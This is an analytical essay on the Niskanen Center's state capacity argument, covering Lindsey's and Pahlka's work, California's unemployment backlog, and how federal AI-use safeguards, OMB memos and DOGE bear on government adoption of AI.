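# The Niskanen Center's state capacity agenda and its application to AI governance

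## The argument that government cannot carry out its own policies, 2021 to 2023

The Niskanen Center is a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its researchers argue that American government often fails because it cannot carry out the policies it adopts, whatever their merits. They call a government's ability to achieve its policy goals "state capacity." Since 2024, Niskanen's fellows have applied this argument to artificial intelligence. Most of Niskanen's writing on AI is about whether government agencies can use it well. The argument also bears on whether government can regulate the companies that build AI, which is a separate question because a government could be good at one and bad at the other.

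Jerry Taylor and Joe Coon left the libertarian Cato Institute after a leadership fight and founded the center in 2015. Most of their first colleagues were also former Cato staff. The center is named after William Niskanen, an economist who had advised Ronald Reagan and chaired Cato. It started out libertarian, dropped the label, and now calls itself moderate. In practice, it supports free markets, an effective welfare state and a carbon tax. Its donors have included the Open Philanthropy Project (for work on legal immigration), the Linden Trust for Conservation (for work on the carbon tax) and the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $400,000 for operations. Its revenue in 2024 was about $10 million.

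The concept of state capacity is older than the center. Political scientists, economic historians and development economists developed it to explain why rich countries tend to have strong, competent states and poor countries weak ones, as Brink Lindsey recounts in *State Capacity* (2021). He uses their definition, which is the ability to collect taxes, enforce law and order, and provide public goods. In *Rethinking State Capacity*, Brian Callaci and Sandeep Vaheesan, two critics of Niskanen's side of the debate, trace the concept further back, to Max Weber's idea of a professional civil service. They note that one of the first uses of the term was in Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold's comparison of two New Deal laws. The farm programme worked because the Department of Agriculture had seventy years of practice to draw on, while the industrial recovery programme had no such department and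 failed.

### Lindsey's 2021 paper

Lindsey, a vice president at Niskanen, wrote his paper in November 2021 to launch the center's Project on State Capacity. He starts with a series of failures: the intelligence behind the Iraq war and the occupation that followed, the evacuation of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis, and COVID-19, which several poorer countries in East Asia handled much better than the United States did.

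Lindsey grants that the Constitution is an obvious possible cause of weak state capacity, since it spreads veto points across two chambers of Congress, a separate executive, the courts and the states, but he calls dwelling on it a waste of time. He considers amendment close to impossible and has no confidence that wholesale change would go in the right direction in the present political climate. He also notes that the same Constitution was in force when the government ran the Marshall Plan and Project Apollo, so the rest of the paper looks for causes among things that changed after about 1960.

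Lindsey finds two reasons why government cannot carry out its own policies. On the right, a reasonable scepticism about big government grew into contempt for government itself. Discretionary domestic spending fell from about 5 percent of GDP in the late 1970s to about 3 percent in 2019. Years of abuse aimed at civil servants made it politically risky to hire more of them or pay them better, so agencies turned to contractors. Democrats, to get around Republican opposition, hid their programmes in tax breaks and split them among overlapping agencies, a style of government that Lindsey's colleague Steven Teles calls "kludgeocracy".

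The left damaged state capacity by accident. The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s wanted the state to do more, but they distrusted it nearly as much as they distrusted business. They therefore added procedural safeguards: public participation in rulemaking, more transparency, and wider rights to sue agencies. Lindsey draws on the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who rejects the two usual defences of these procedures. The first is that they make agencies legitimate, but they have not made conservatives who dislike the regulatory state dislike it any less. The second is that they stop special interests from capturing agencies, but complicated procedures favour whoever has the resources to master them, which usually means industry. Lindsey calls the result a "vetocracy", Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which many actors can each block a decision and few can make one.

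The figures he relies on most are about staffing. Federal spending has grown about fivefold since 1960 after inflation, while the civilian workforce, at 2.1 million, is only slightly larger than it was in Eisenhower's last year. The government now spends roughly as much on contractors as on its own payroll. These figures are good evidence that spending per employee has risen, but weaker evidence that agencies perform worse, since much of the growth went into programmes like Social Security and Medicare, which can spend another billion dollars without a proportionate increase in clerks.

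Lindsey picks five areas for reform: the federal workforce, tax collection, information technology, environmental review and pandemic response. He wants looser rules on hiring, firing and pay, and a younger civil service. Among federal IT workers, those over 50 outnumbered those under 30 by 19 to 1. He also wants money for the Internal Revenue Service, whose enforcement budget fell by a quarter between 2011 and 2018. He blames environmental review for much of the delay and cost of American construction. He says the health agencies could not adapt to an emergency. After Pfizer submitted its vaccine data, for example, the Food and Drug Administration scheduled its review meeting for about three weeks later, while some 2,000 Americans were dying every day.

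The technology section matters most for what Niskanen did later, and it is nearly all diagnosis. Lindsey argues that tight budgets lead agencies to patch old systems when they should replace them, and that procurement rules are so complicated that only a few big contractors can follow them. The rules also push agencies into waterfall development, which means fixing all the requirements before building starts and learning little from users until the end. His main example is healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. The agency in charge had about three contractors for every employee and issued orders before it knew the key technical requirements. Its contracts also left it to pay for overruns however badly the site worked. Lindsey says Washington should overhaul how it buys and uses technology, but he offers no draft rule, budget or staffing plan.

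### *Recoding America*

Jennifer Pahlka brought experience from inside government to the argument. She had founded Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments build digital services, served as deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, and helped start the United States Digital Service. She later joined Niskanen. Her book *Recoding America* came out in 2023, and she explained its argument in a McKinsey podcast interview, *Delivering services to the public—digitally—with Jennifer Pahlka*.

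Waterfall development is central to her argument too, and she explains why it fails. An agency spends years collecting requirements, hands thousands of them to a development team, and sees nothing until the work is finished. Nobody ranks the requirements or tests them with users along the way. She calls the result a "concrete boat" because it sinks as soon as it touches water. Oversight makes the problem worse because auditors check whether the team has met the requirements on schedule. Software that no one can use can pass, while a team that changes its plan after learning something looks late. She proposes launching something small and adding to it, which forces someone to decide what comes first. In Boston, a Code for America team built a website showing parents which public schools their child could apply to. The team had a trial version within a couple of weeks, and city staff told her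 that ordinary procurement would have taken at least two years and $2 million.

Pahlka criticises the distinction the federal government has used since the 1960s to decide what to outsource. Its own employees do "inherently governmental" work, which includes policy, and it buys commercial work, which includes software. But the people who write the software for a benefits programme settle questions of policy as they go, and their choices can determine whether the policy succeeds. Pahlka would keep contracting, but she wants enough people in-house who understand how the service works, and where it breaks, to tell contractors what to build.

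She attributes this to a class system that ranks people who write policy above those who deliver it. By her account, two members of Congress once asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies, to take charge of digital strategy. OMB's deputy director declined because the work was "operational in nature". She later extended the complaint to lawmaking. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025), she described Congress as the top of a waterfall, sending laws down through the hierarchy and losing control of what happens next.

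### California's unemployment insurance in 2020

Three chapters of the book are about California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. CalMatters (2023) quotes a passage in which Pahlka calls it the "most emblematic" of all the technology disasters she had worked on. The department had processed 8.7 million claims between March and late July 2020, but a million people were still waiting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom announces ‘strike team’ for California’s unemployment agency* (2020). Governor Gavin Newsom gave Pahlka and Yolanda Richardson, his secretary of government operations, 45 days to draft a plan.

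Pahlka found that the core of the system worked well, and that anyone whose claim went straight through it got paid quickly. Most people blamed COBOL, the decades-old programming language in which the core was written, and Lindsey did too a year later. The trouble lay in the layers that the department had added in the 1990s and 2000s, which barely communicated with the core or with each other. A claim that needed one of those layers had to wait for staff to handle it. For example, the department had no automatic way to check identities, so staff processed 40 percent of new claims by hand, according to the strike team's findings reported in StateScoop's *California ‘strike team’ found unemployment agency was ‘reactive,’ recommends two-week reset*.

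That work took years to learn. New staff received an 800-page manual. One claims processor kept apologising to Pahlka's colleague for being the new guy, though he had been there 17 years. He told her that the people who really knew the job had been there 25 years or more. The department hired more than 5,000 people during the pandemic and had to pull experienced staff off the backlog to train them, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (2020). In the short run, hiring therefore left fewer experienced staff to process claims. Meanwhile, the legislature kept adding requirements.

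A simpler explanation is that no office could have absorbed such a surge. *Recommendations to Set Path for Reform at the Employment Development Department* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020) also cites the record volume of claims, and Pahlka says that every state had a backlog. She argues that the rules made it impossible to expand. New Jersey has 7,119 pages of regulations on unemployment insurance, too many for anyone to learn in a month. The two explanations can both be true, with the surge starting the backlog and the complexity of the rules prolonging it, though one state's experience cannot show how much each contributed.

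The size of the backlog is also in some doubt. The California State Auditor concluded that the strike team's recommended counting method overstated the number of people whose payments the department was holding up. On December 15, 2020, the public dashboard listed 312,700 continuing claims as pending action by the department, but payment on 308,000 of them did not depend on any such action.

Lindsey treats old technology and thin budgets as leading causes of government's failure to carry out its policies. Pahlka thinks the technology mostly reflects decades of accumulated policy, so new software on top of the old rules would fail again, and that too much money can do harm. California once had the second-lowest food stamp participation rate in the country and an expensive online application with 212 questions, while Maine spent far less on its system and ranked near the top. Since her book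 appeared, Pahlka has suggested using AI to find the contradictions and dead provisions in such rules, perhaps cutting the 800-page manual to 50 pages. She worries that governments will use AI to cope with the complexity and leave it in place. California has since begun a billion-dollar overhaul of its unemployment system. Asked about it in KQED's *Inside California’s Billion-Dollar Bet to Overhaul Its Embattled Unemployment System*, Pahlka said that she had no magic wand for fixing unemployment insurance.

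### Has American state capacity declined?

Lindsey's argument depends on government having become less capable, but he mostly infers this decline. He in effect compares the best of one era, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, with the worst of another, the response to Hurricane Katrina and the launch of healthcare.gov. His own paper includes a large counterexample from 2020, Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that helped bring COVID-19 vaccines to market in record time.

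*Accounting for State Capacity*, in American Affairs, says most political scientists agree that the country has less state capacity than it did in the early twentieth century. It gives the "cascade of rigidity" as a popular explanation, using Pahlka's phrase for the way flexible rules become stricter as they pass down a hierarchy. The early twentieth century is a strange benchmark, though. In Skocpol and Finegold's study, the Department of Agriculture stood out because the rest of the federal government was so weak.

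Nicholas Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, noted that no meaningful measures of bureaucratic capacity over time existed, and built one from 190 million personnel records. He scored 261 agencies on the education, experience and pay of their policymaking staff, and on the number of those staff and their share of the workforce. At any given moment, an agency one standard deviation above average was 12 percent more likely to finish a pending regulation. The scores also behave quite differently from simple headcounts, which is a problem for an argument that rests on headcounts. But they start in 1998, decades after the supposed turning point, and they cover the making of policy, whereas Pahlka's complaint is about delivery.

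In *State Capacity and American Power*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist David Lewis (2026) asserts that state capacity has decayed over the long term. He supports this much as Lindsey does, with conspicuous failures and with spending that has outgrown staff. (His employment series shows a 26 percent rise between the 1960s and 2025, more than Lindsey's but still tiny compared with the growth in spending.) But he also reports that empirical work, Bednar's in particular, finds policymaking capacity slow to change, at least through 2024. Some agencies, such as the State Department, lost capacity, and others, such as the Department of Defense, gained it.

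The two halves of Lewis's paper are compatible if one separates the capacity to make and manage policy from the capacity to deliver services. Lewis thinks that the federal government is good at making policy, buying and managing, but poor at delivering anything directly, because it has handed delivery to contractors, grantees and the states. Citizens then do not see what government does for them and will not support paying for it. So delivery may well have declined, but nobody in this debate has measured it over the period that Lindsey's causal story requires. The cuts of 2025 are a separate development, after which Lewis puts federal employment in 2026 at its lowest since 1966.

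Critics on the left dispute the cause of the decline more than the decline itself. They criticize the "abundance" movement, to which Niskanen belongs and whose adherents argue that too many procedural rules keep America from building housing, energy and infrastructure. The movement's best-known statement is Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*. Callaci and Vaheesan, who work at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, answer that the movement relies on anecdotes. They argue that California's high-speed rail, its favourite example, suffered mainly from too little funding and from American inexperience with such projects. They also cite a 2014 Government Accountability Office estimate that 95 percent of federal actions covered by environmental review law qualify for an exemption and only 1 percent need a full impact statement. That estimate is weaker evidence against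 the movement than it seems, because it counts actions regardless of size, and the few that need a full statement are likely to include the big projects that Lindsey has in mind.

Their deeper claim is that the government usually lacks the will to act against the rich and powerful. It has plenty of capacity for war, prisons and audits of the poor, and Florida recently built an immigration detention centre in the Everglades within days. But by their own account the governor used emergency powers to do it, so the speed came from skipping procedure, the mechanism Lindsey describes. The example does show that skipping procedure can speed up bad projects as readily as good ones.

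Callaci and Vaheesan also argue that public input makes government more capable over time, because officials learn from it what is going wrong. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed banning noncompete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival employer, it received 26,000 comments and used them to improve the rule. The rule took five years from the first petition, and then a single judge in Texas blocked it nationwide. Callaci and Vaheesan blame the courts and suspect understaffing, though Lindsey could cite the same case as an example of vetocracy. Both they and Lindsey want a bigger, more permanent and more professional civil service.

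## Why safeguards on government AI can stop its use: Pahlka's case in 2024

In 2024, Pahlka applied this argument to the rules that the Biden administration was writing for artificial intelligence. She did so in testimony to a Senate committee in January, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), and in a longer essay in September, *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). The essay covers only government's own use of AI, although the rules she criticises often cover private companies too. She also told the senators that AI safety experts were better suited than she was to discuss constraints. Her argument is therefore not a case against regulating AI companies.

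Pahlka testified that the amount of constraint matters less than people think. Congress could restrict agencies tightly and still get the harms it feared, or order them to adopt AI quickly and still miss the benefits. The result in either case depends on whether people in the agency understand its systems, its policy goals and the technology. She said Biden's AI order struck a "reasonable balance" and worried mainly about how officials would apply it. She also thought much of the status quo was not worth protecting. One in six food stamp eligibility decisions was wrong in substance, and the error rate rose to 44 percent when procedural mistakes were included.

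One of Pahlka's stories was about Jez Humble, an engineer at the government technology office 18F, who tried to buy cloud computing. Customers pay for cloud computing as they use it, so Humble could not say in advance how much he needed. The contracting officer could not request bids without a fixed quantity. After two hours, the officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually bought the service, but on worse terms than a company would have got. Pahlka expects AI to fit these rules even less well. A system developed on one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another hospital, so an agency has to keep testing after the purchase, but the rules are written as if the work is finished by then.

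### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka's main example of how sensible rules turn into bad practice is the Federal Information Security Management Act, which gives government software teams a menu of about 300 security controls. A competent team should pick the controls that suit its project and spend the rest of its time on testing. But even a simple website needs signatures from several levels of management before it can launch, and the people at those levels usually cannot tell which controls matter. A manager who approves a shorter list will share the blame if hackers get in, while insisting on all 300 causes a delay that does the manager little harm. Compliance officers have even less reason to approve a shorter list.

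So teams routinely have to implement all 300 controls, which adds months and sometimes years. That leaves less time for testing, which improves security more than many of the controls do. The software ends up less secure than if the team had used the discretion the law gave it. This is an example of the cascade of rigidity, in which a rule becomes strict without anyone deciding that it should be.

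Several layers of approval can block many plans even when each layer usually approves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six layers must approve the team's shorter plan, and that each approves with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The plan gets through with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. To get 90 percent of such plans through, each layer would have to approve about 98 percent of the time. Real managers don't decide independently. Some will trust the layer below them, which improves the odds, and others will be put off by a colleague's objection. But a team that expects rejection may never propose the shorter plan.

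The satellite case in her testimony shows how a rule can become stricter as it passes down a bureaucracy. In 1996, Congress told OMB to give agencies high-level guidance on making their software systems work together. The guidance mentioned one component as an example. Lower-level officials turned the example into a recommendation, and others turned the recommendation into a requirement. Years later, the team writing software for new GPS satellites could not remove the component, even though it broke the software, because people throughout the hierarchy believed that Congress had mandated it. The project went years over schedule and billions of dollars over budget.

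Her second example is about hiring. In 2017, Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software. The Defense Digital Service, which ran the contest, wanted to hire him. His résumé listed the programming tools he had used, but a human resources officer did not recognise them as the "wide range of knowledge of computer requirements" in the job description and rejected him. When the team objected, Cable was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply.

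The law does not say that only human resources staff may judge candidates. Agencies adopted the practice to keep bias out of hiring, and it is now so common that many officials think anything else is illegal. Cable got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened, so a system meant to end patronage favoured a candidate with friends inside.

These stories make the mechanism believable, but Pahlka chose them because they went wrong. She calls the cascade "the predominant dynamic" in government without counting how often teams ask to use their discretion and get permission.

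### Biden's order and OMB's guidance

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and OMB published draft instructions to agencies two days later. It issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. Pahlka lists four of the required safeguards: consulting the public, studying the effects on equity, letting people appeal an AI's decision, and letting them opt out. She finds all four reasonable on paper but expects them to obstruct agencies' use of AI.

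On consultation, Pahlka cites a Government Accountability Office finding that making a regulation through formal notice and comment takes four years on average. AI technology goes out of date in months, so she calls such a delay a "death sentence". But agencies have quicker ways to consult. OMB took comments on its own draft memo for about a month and published the final version less than five months after the draft. She would presumably reply that a cautious agency will choose the slow, formal route because it is easier to defend.

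Her point about equity studies has more evidence behind it. A 2021 Biden order had already required agencies to plan for racial equity, and a review of 25 agencies found that 21 had serious trouble getting the data they needed. Privacy law restricts what data agencies may hold, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes it hard to ask the public for more. She added in her testimony that contractors control some of the data. One safeguard can therefore stop an agency from complying with another.

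Pahlka took her example for opt-outs and appeals from Bagley and another law professor, Dan Ho. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Nobody needs a right to opt out of this or appeal against it, but Pahlka thought the new guidance seemed to require both. If the Postal Service had to switch off its address-reading systems until it complied, it could barely function.

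Most of Pahlka's case is prediction. She names no AI system that an agency shut down or abandoned because of consultation, an equity study or an opt-out, and the Postal Service did not switch off its mail-reading machines. She asks her readers to imagine such cases, based on what happened with computer security and hiring. But the trouble with equity data had already happened, as had one small overreaction to the new guidance. An official in charge of a healthcare data programme told researchers that certain programs submitting data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. The agency eventually corrected the mistake.

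### Enablement

Pahlka does not think looser rules would solve the problem. She writes that "we need constraints on the use of AI", and that choosing between strict and loose ones is like arguing over the safety features of cars while neglecting to teach anyone to drive. Her alternative is "enablement", in which leaders ask what is stopping an agency from doing its job, remove it, and then judge the agency by its results. She would also keep some mandates, and at the January hearing she told senators to pair them with enablement, according to the notes in Akin Gump's *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024).

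In Pahlka's example, a congressional office asked her how to force an agency to perform better. She answered that Congress had been giving the agency orders for decades without improving it, and suggested asking what constraints Congress might remove. The agency had almost no say in how it spent its money, because a slow process fixed the spending on each project long in advance. She proposed a working capital fund, a pool of money that an agency can draw on as needs arise, and the staffers agreed. She does not report whether the agency got the fund or did any better with it, and she concedes that the fund would not necessarily help with AI.

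Pahlka ends with two recent projects. In 2024, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) piloted Direct File, a free tool for filing taxes online. Of the users surveyed, 90 percent rated it excellent or above average, and 86 percent said it had increased their trust in the agency. In the same season, the Department of Education botched its new application form for federal student aid and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of parents' income. Pahlka attributes the difference to the people involved. The IRS had assembled an internal team that could build something, test it and change it quickly, while the Department of Education relied on rigid contracts.

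The two projects are less comparable than Pahlka suggests. Direct File was an optional pilot, whereas students across the country depended on the aid form. Neither project used AI, as far as she knew. She also says the Department of Education was free to contract more flexibly and did not. Removing a constraint may therefore achieve little if officials have grown used to it.

The two projects' fortunes have since reversed. The IRS expanded Direct File to 25 states for the 2025 filing season, then told those states in November 2025 that it would not offer the tool in 2026. In September 2025, Pahlka and Menchaca's newsletter, *Eating Policy*, ran a headline about how the student aid team had recovered. Pahlka had written that "people, not rules, build state capacity". The next administration was still able to close Direct File, although it had the people it needed and its users were satisfied.

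### The case for the safeguards

Governments increasingly delegate services to algorithms that companies maintain and operate, according to Forrester's *The New U.S. Federal AI Policy Demands Government And Private Sector Tech Leaders Embrace Responsible, Explainable AI*. A faulty program can harm more people than a caseworker who misunderstands a rule, because it repeats the mistake with everyone who fits the pattern, not just the people on one caseload. Those people cannot switch to another government, and the ones who most need benefits are often the least able to fight a wrong decision. Pahlka's food stamp figures also give a reason for caution, since an agency that already makes so many mistakes may not notice when a new system makes more.

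*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) gives two federal examples. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses predictive models to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Medicare has planned to test AI in deciding whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Pahlka wants agencies to launch something small and learn from its failures, but a failure in these programmes could mean that nobody calls a suicidal veteran or that a patient goes without treatment. These risks are a good reason to test before launch and to have a person check the result.

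Appeals also fit Pahlka's own method better than she allows, because a person who appeals a wrong decision gives the agency the kind of information from users that she says it lacks. Callaci and Vaheesan make a similar argument about public comments. Some free-market advocates want firm rules too. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use of AI*, published by the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls for human oversight and enforceable accountability, including for AI that agencies get from vendors.

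OMB had also anticipated some of Pahlka's complaints. It received 208 comments on the draft and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters said the definitions would cover harmless uses, and OMB adjusted the definitions. It promised shared templates and encouraged agencies to use their existing procedures for notifying people. The draft had implied that agencies must consider not deploying a system after negative public feedback, but Pahlka acknowledges that OMB later clarified that such feedback did not automatically end a project.

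The final memo was narrower than her essay suggests. The safeguards applied only to AI that affected people's rights or safety, and OMB told agencies to consider whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action. A machine that reads envelopes hardly meets that test. OMB also listed uses it presumed to be risky, but an agency's chief AI officer could exempt one after a written risk assessment.

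Still, the exemption worked in just the way Pahlka worries about. The chief AI officer had to sign it personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year. Commenters had worried that these officers would waive the safeguards too freely, so OMB added yearly certification and public summaries for waivers as well. These checks on abuse are sensible, but they also mean that an officer who grants an exemption takes on paperwork and personal risk that refusing would avoid.

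Erie Meyer, the first employee of the U.S. Digital Service, raised a different objection in 2026, this time to private funders. In FedScoop's *When philanthropy mandates AI solutions, taxpayers pay the price*, she wrote that the philanthropies of Steve Ballmer, Bill Gates and other technology billionaires pay for work on government services only if it uses AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, her team had once watched veterans applying for health care press "submit" repeatedly because they could not tell whether the form had gone through. One line of code stopped the duplicate applications. She argued that a team with a fix like that could not apply for funding under the new grant conditions.

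Pahlka replied in an essay, "Yes, philanthropy should fund AI in government". According to Johnson's *The Responsible AI Cage*, the essay argues that people already use AI to deal with medical bills and taxes, so they will expect as much from government, and that AI coding tools could make agencies less dependent on their vendors. Johnson answers that the companies selling AI did much to create those expectations. Pahlka has a stake in the question, since she founded the Recoding America Fund, which helped to launch a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. The call is for teams using AI to improve services and teams removing the barriers that keep governments from building with it, according to StateScoop's *States have a chance to finally fix their benefits systems*.

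The exchange was about grants, so it does not settle whether OMB's safeguards were too strict. But it exposes a gap in Pahlka's 2024 essay, where she warns of a "potentially irresponsible lack of use" but says little about how an agency should decide that it does not need AI. She and Meyer disagree less than the exchange suggests. Meyer would rather abolish a pointless form than have AI help people fill it in, and Pahlka warned the Senate about agencies sprinkling "advanced tech fairy dust" on their problems. A grant that requires AI before anyone has studied the problem is also the kind of mandate that Pahlka says does not help anyone do the work.

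### OMB's new memo in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. That left OMB's memo in force, but three days into his term he ordered OMB to revise it, and the replacement came out on April 3, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes," a complaint similar to Pahlka's.

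The rules changed less than the announcement implied. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new guidance as similar to the old, and Langevin's comparison of the two memos mostly bears this out:

| Safeguard | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Required | Required |
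| Independent review | By the chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Notice to the public | Required | Agencies encouraged to consult users and the public |
| Opt-outs | Required for AI affecting rights | Dropped |
| Appeals | Required for AI affecting rights | Required |
| Small pilots | No special exemption | Exempt from the full requirements, under conditions |

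OMB removed the opt-outs and softened the consultation that Pahlka had criticised, and kept the appeals. The exemption for pilots suits her preference for starting small. OMB also began requiring a named person to sign to accept the risk of each high-impact system. This could shorten the chain of approvals if the signature is final, but if other approvers can still block the system, it adds another person with a reason to refuse.

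None of this shows that her prediction was right. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt the safeguards or stop using the AI in question, and OMB replaced the memo four months later, too soon to tell whether consultations would take years or one complaint could stop a project. OMB changed the rules because a new president wanted faster adoption, and he would probably have changed them however well they were working.

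The limited evidence on compliance points to neglect as much as to excessive caution. Langevin cites a 2023 study of earlier federal AI requirements, which could confirm fewer than 40 percent of the required actions as completed. Nearly half of agencies had not published their required lists of AI uses. These findings do not fit well with a theory in which officials follow every rule strictly. But the same agency may ignore an order to publish a list that nobody is waiting for while its compliance officers hold up a software launch that needs their signatures. A strict rule from OMB may therefore do nothing in one agency and stop a project in another.

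Langevin wants more consistent safeguards than the 2025 memo provides, but she agrees with Pahlka that the outcome depends on agency capacity. OMB now leaves more of the design of safeguards to each agency, which helps those with experts and established procedures. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body whose work touches on the disputed use of algorithms in criminal justice, was still working out how to grant or refuse a waiver.

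## The reform programme and federal adoption of AI, December 2024 to late 2026

*The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway 2024) sets out what the White House and Congress would have to change so that more agencies could build up expertise and working procedures, which takes years. Andrew Greenway had helped found the British government's digital service and then co-founded a consultancy, Public Digital. Niskanen published the report in December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office. Only a few paragraphs deal with safeguards on AI, and they repeat Pahlka's warning that officials would apply the safeguards too strictly. Pahlka and Greenway's remedy is capable staff with more discretion, which they also propose for most of government's other problems.

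### Four areas of reform

The report divides the work into four areas, which Niskanen's State Capacity Initiative now uses and has turned into aims for legislation.

| Area | Proposals in 2024 | Niskanen's aim in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | End most self-assessments in hiring within two years; give managers a say in choosing candidates; cut the number of ways to contest discipline | A civil service law covering hiring, pay, job classification and performance |
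| Proceduralism | Reform the Paperwork Reduction Act; make it harder to sue agencies over minor procedural faults; remove an old rule for each new one | Reform of the main laws on administrative procedure, environmental review and paperwork |
| Digital infrastructure | Fund lasting teams in place of one-off projects; give the central digital teams more money | Congress and agencies adopt the product operating model as standard |
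| Feedback loops | Ask agencies what they are learning, not only whether they are on schedule; give Congress more expert staff | Laws written with implementation in mind; oversight that looks at outcomes |

The personnel proposals respond to a hiring system that rarely tests applicants. In 90 percent of federal hiring, candidates rate their own skills and human resources staff check their résumés, often for the exact words of the job description. Jack Cable's rejection by the Pentagon fits this pattern. Only 51 percent of these job postings lead to an offer. In the rest, managers abandon the hiring process after months of work because nobody on the shortlist looks qualified.

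The digital proposals centre on the product operating model. In the usual project model, an agency develops software by the waterfall method, then cuts the team to a small maintenance crew after launch. When the law changes or users get stuck, the agency has to ask for money again and restart the cycle. Under the product model, a small permanent team studies the problem, tests the riskiest part first and adds staff as it learns what it needs.

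Agencies can't make this switch alone, because Congress and OMB control how they get money. A request for $1 million takes about as much paperwork as one for $100 million, so few managers start small. Pahlka and Greenway want Congress to provide continuing funds and require agencies to show they have competent staff when they request a budget.

Pahlka and Greenway acknowledge that their graphs comparing the costs of the two models are fictional. Their best real example is Universal Credit, which merged six British welfare payments into one. After three years and £425 million, the programme had not delivered a working service to any claimant. A new team of 15, which combined policy, software and frontline experience, then tried the benefit on 100 people in a small part of south London. Within weeks the team found problems nobody had foreseen, such as how to define a couple. Universal Credit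 now serves more than five million households.

The government replaced the team, the leadership and the method together, so the case can't show which change mattered most. The outcome also depended on a minister who watched a video of two claimants, admitted the policy was wrong and changed it immediately. To do the same, an American official would often need Congress to change the law. Pahlka and Greenway accept that their hopes for frank discussion between Congress and agencies "may sound enormously naive", but they argue the present arrangement serves neither side.

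### The Recoding America Fund and Niskanen's new president

Pahlka came to think her ideas lacked a constituency, and in October 2025 she launched the Recoding America Fund to build one. It aims to spend $120 million over six years on reform in federal and state government, and its four priorities closely match Niskanen's, according to FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government*. Its advisers include Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively. Michael Leahy, a former Maryland chief information officer, welcomed the fund but wanted to hear more about which problems it would tackle and how. The fund had raised just under $40 million by Pahlka's 2026 interview in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*.

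Pahlka chairs the fund's board, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Jennifer Pahlka*, and the Niskanen Center's *Jennifer Pahlka* lists her as a senior fellow. Tavlas (2026), in *Niskanen Center announces leadership transition*, reported that Ted Gayer stepped down as Niskanen's president after nearly four years and that Richard Lyman, the chair of its board, became acting president on March 1, 2026. The Niskanen Center's *Richard (R.J.) Lyman* now lists him as president. Lyman has first-hand experience of the procedural side of the agenda because he once oversaw the rewriting of Massachusetts' environmental review rules.

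### DOGE

Pahlka and Greenway had asked for large structural changes and more money for the government's digital teams. In January 2025, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a drive to cut and modernise federal agencies that Elon Musk led for its first four months. DOGE brought large changes, but the administration repurposed the U.S. Digital Service to house it and abolished 18F. DOGE is therefore a rough test of whether disruption helps when many of the people who could build something better are leaving.

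Pahlka did not condemn DOGE. When she announced her fund, she wrote that DOGE was "moving the Overton window for the speed and scale of change", meaning that it had made faster and bigger reforms politically acceptable. Her claim is about what politicians will now consider, so it could be true even if DOGE did serious harm. In the ChinaTalk interview, she also warned against civil service reforms that would bring a culture of fear and mass turnover with every new president.

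Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) describes three kinds of damage. First, agencies lost technical staff. About a quarter of federal job listings asking for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation and easy to dismiss when the cuts began. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000. Second, DOGE presented AI as a way to reduce staff, which gave remaining employees a reason to stall or quietly block pilots. Third, several courts found that DOGE personnel had obtained private data without being able to explain a legitimate need for it, which may make agencies warier of sharing data in future.

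The evidence that DOGE reduced federal capacity is much stronger than the evidence that it slowed AI adoption. Brookings concluded only that DOGE "may have" made adoption harder. That caution is right, because nobody has counted how many AI specialists left, and agencies reported far more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, although the number might have risen faster without the cuts.

### What agencies reported

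The figures on federal AI use come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). It combines the lists of AI uses that agencies published from 2023 to 2025 with federal job listings, OMB memos, comments to the White House science office, and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies.

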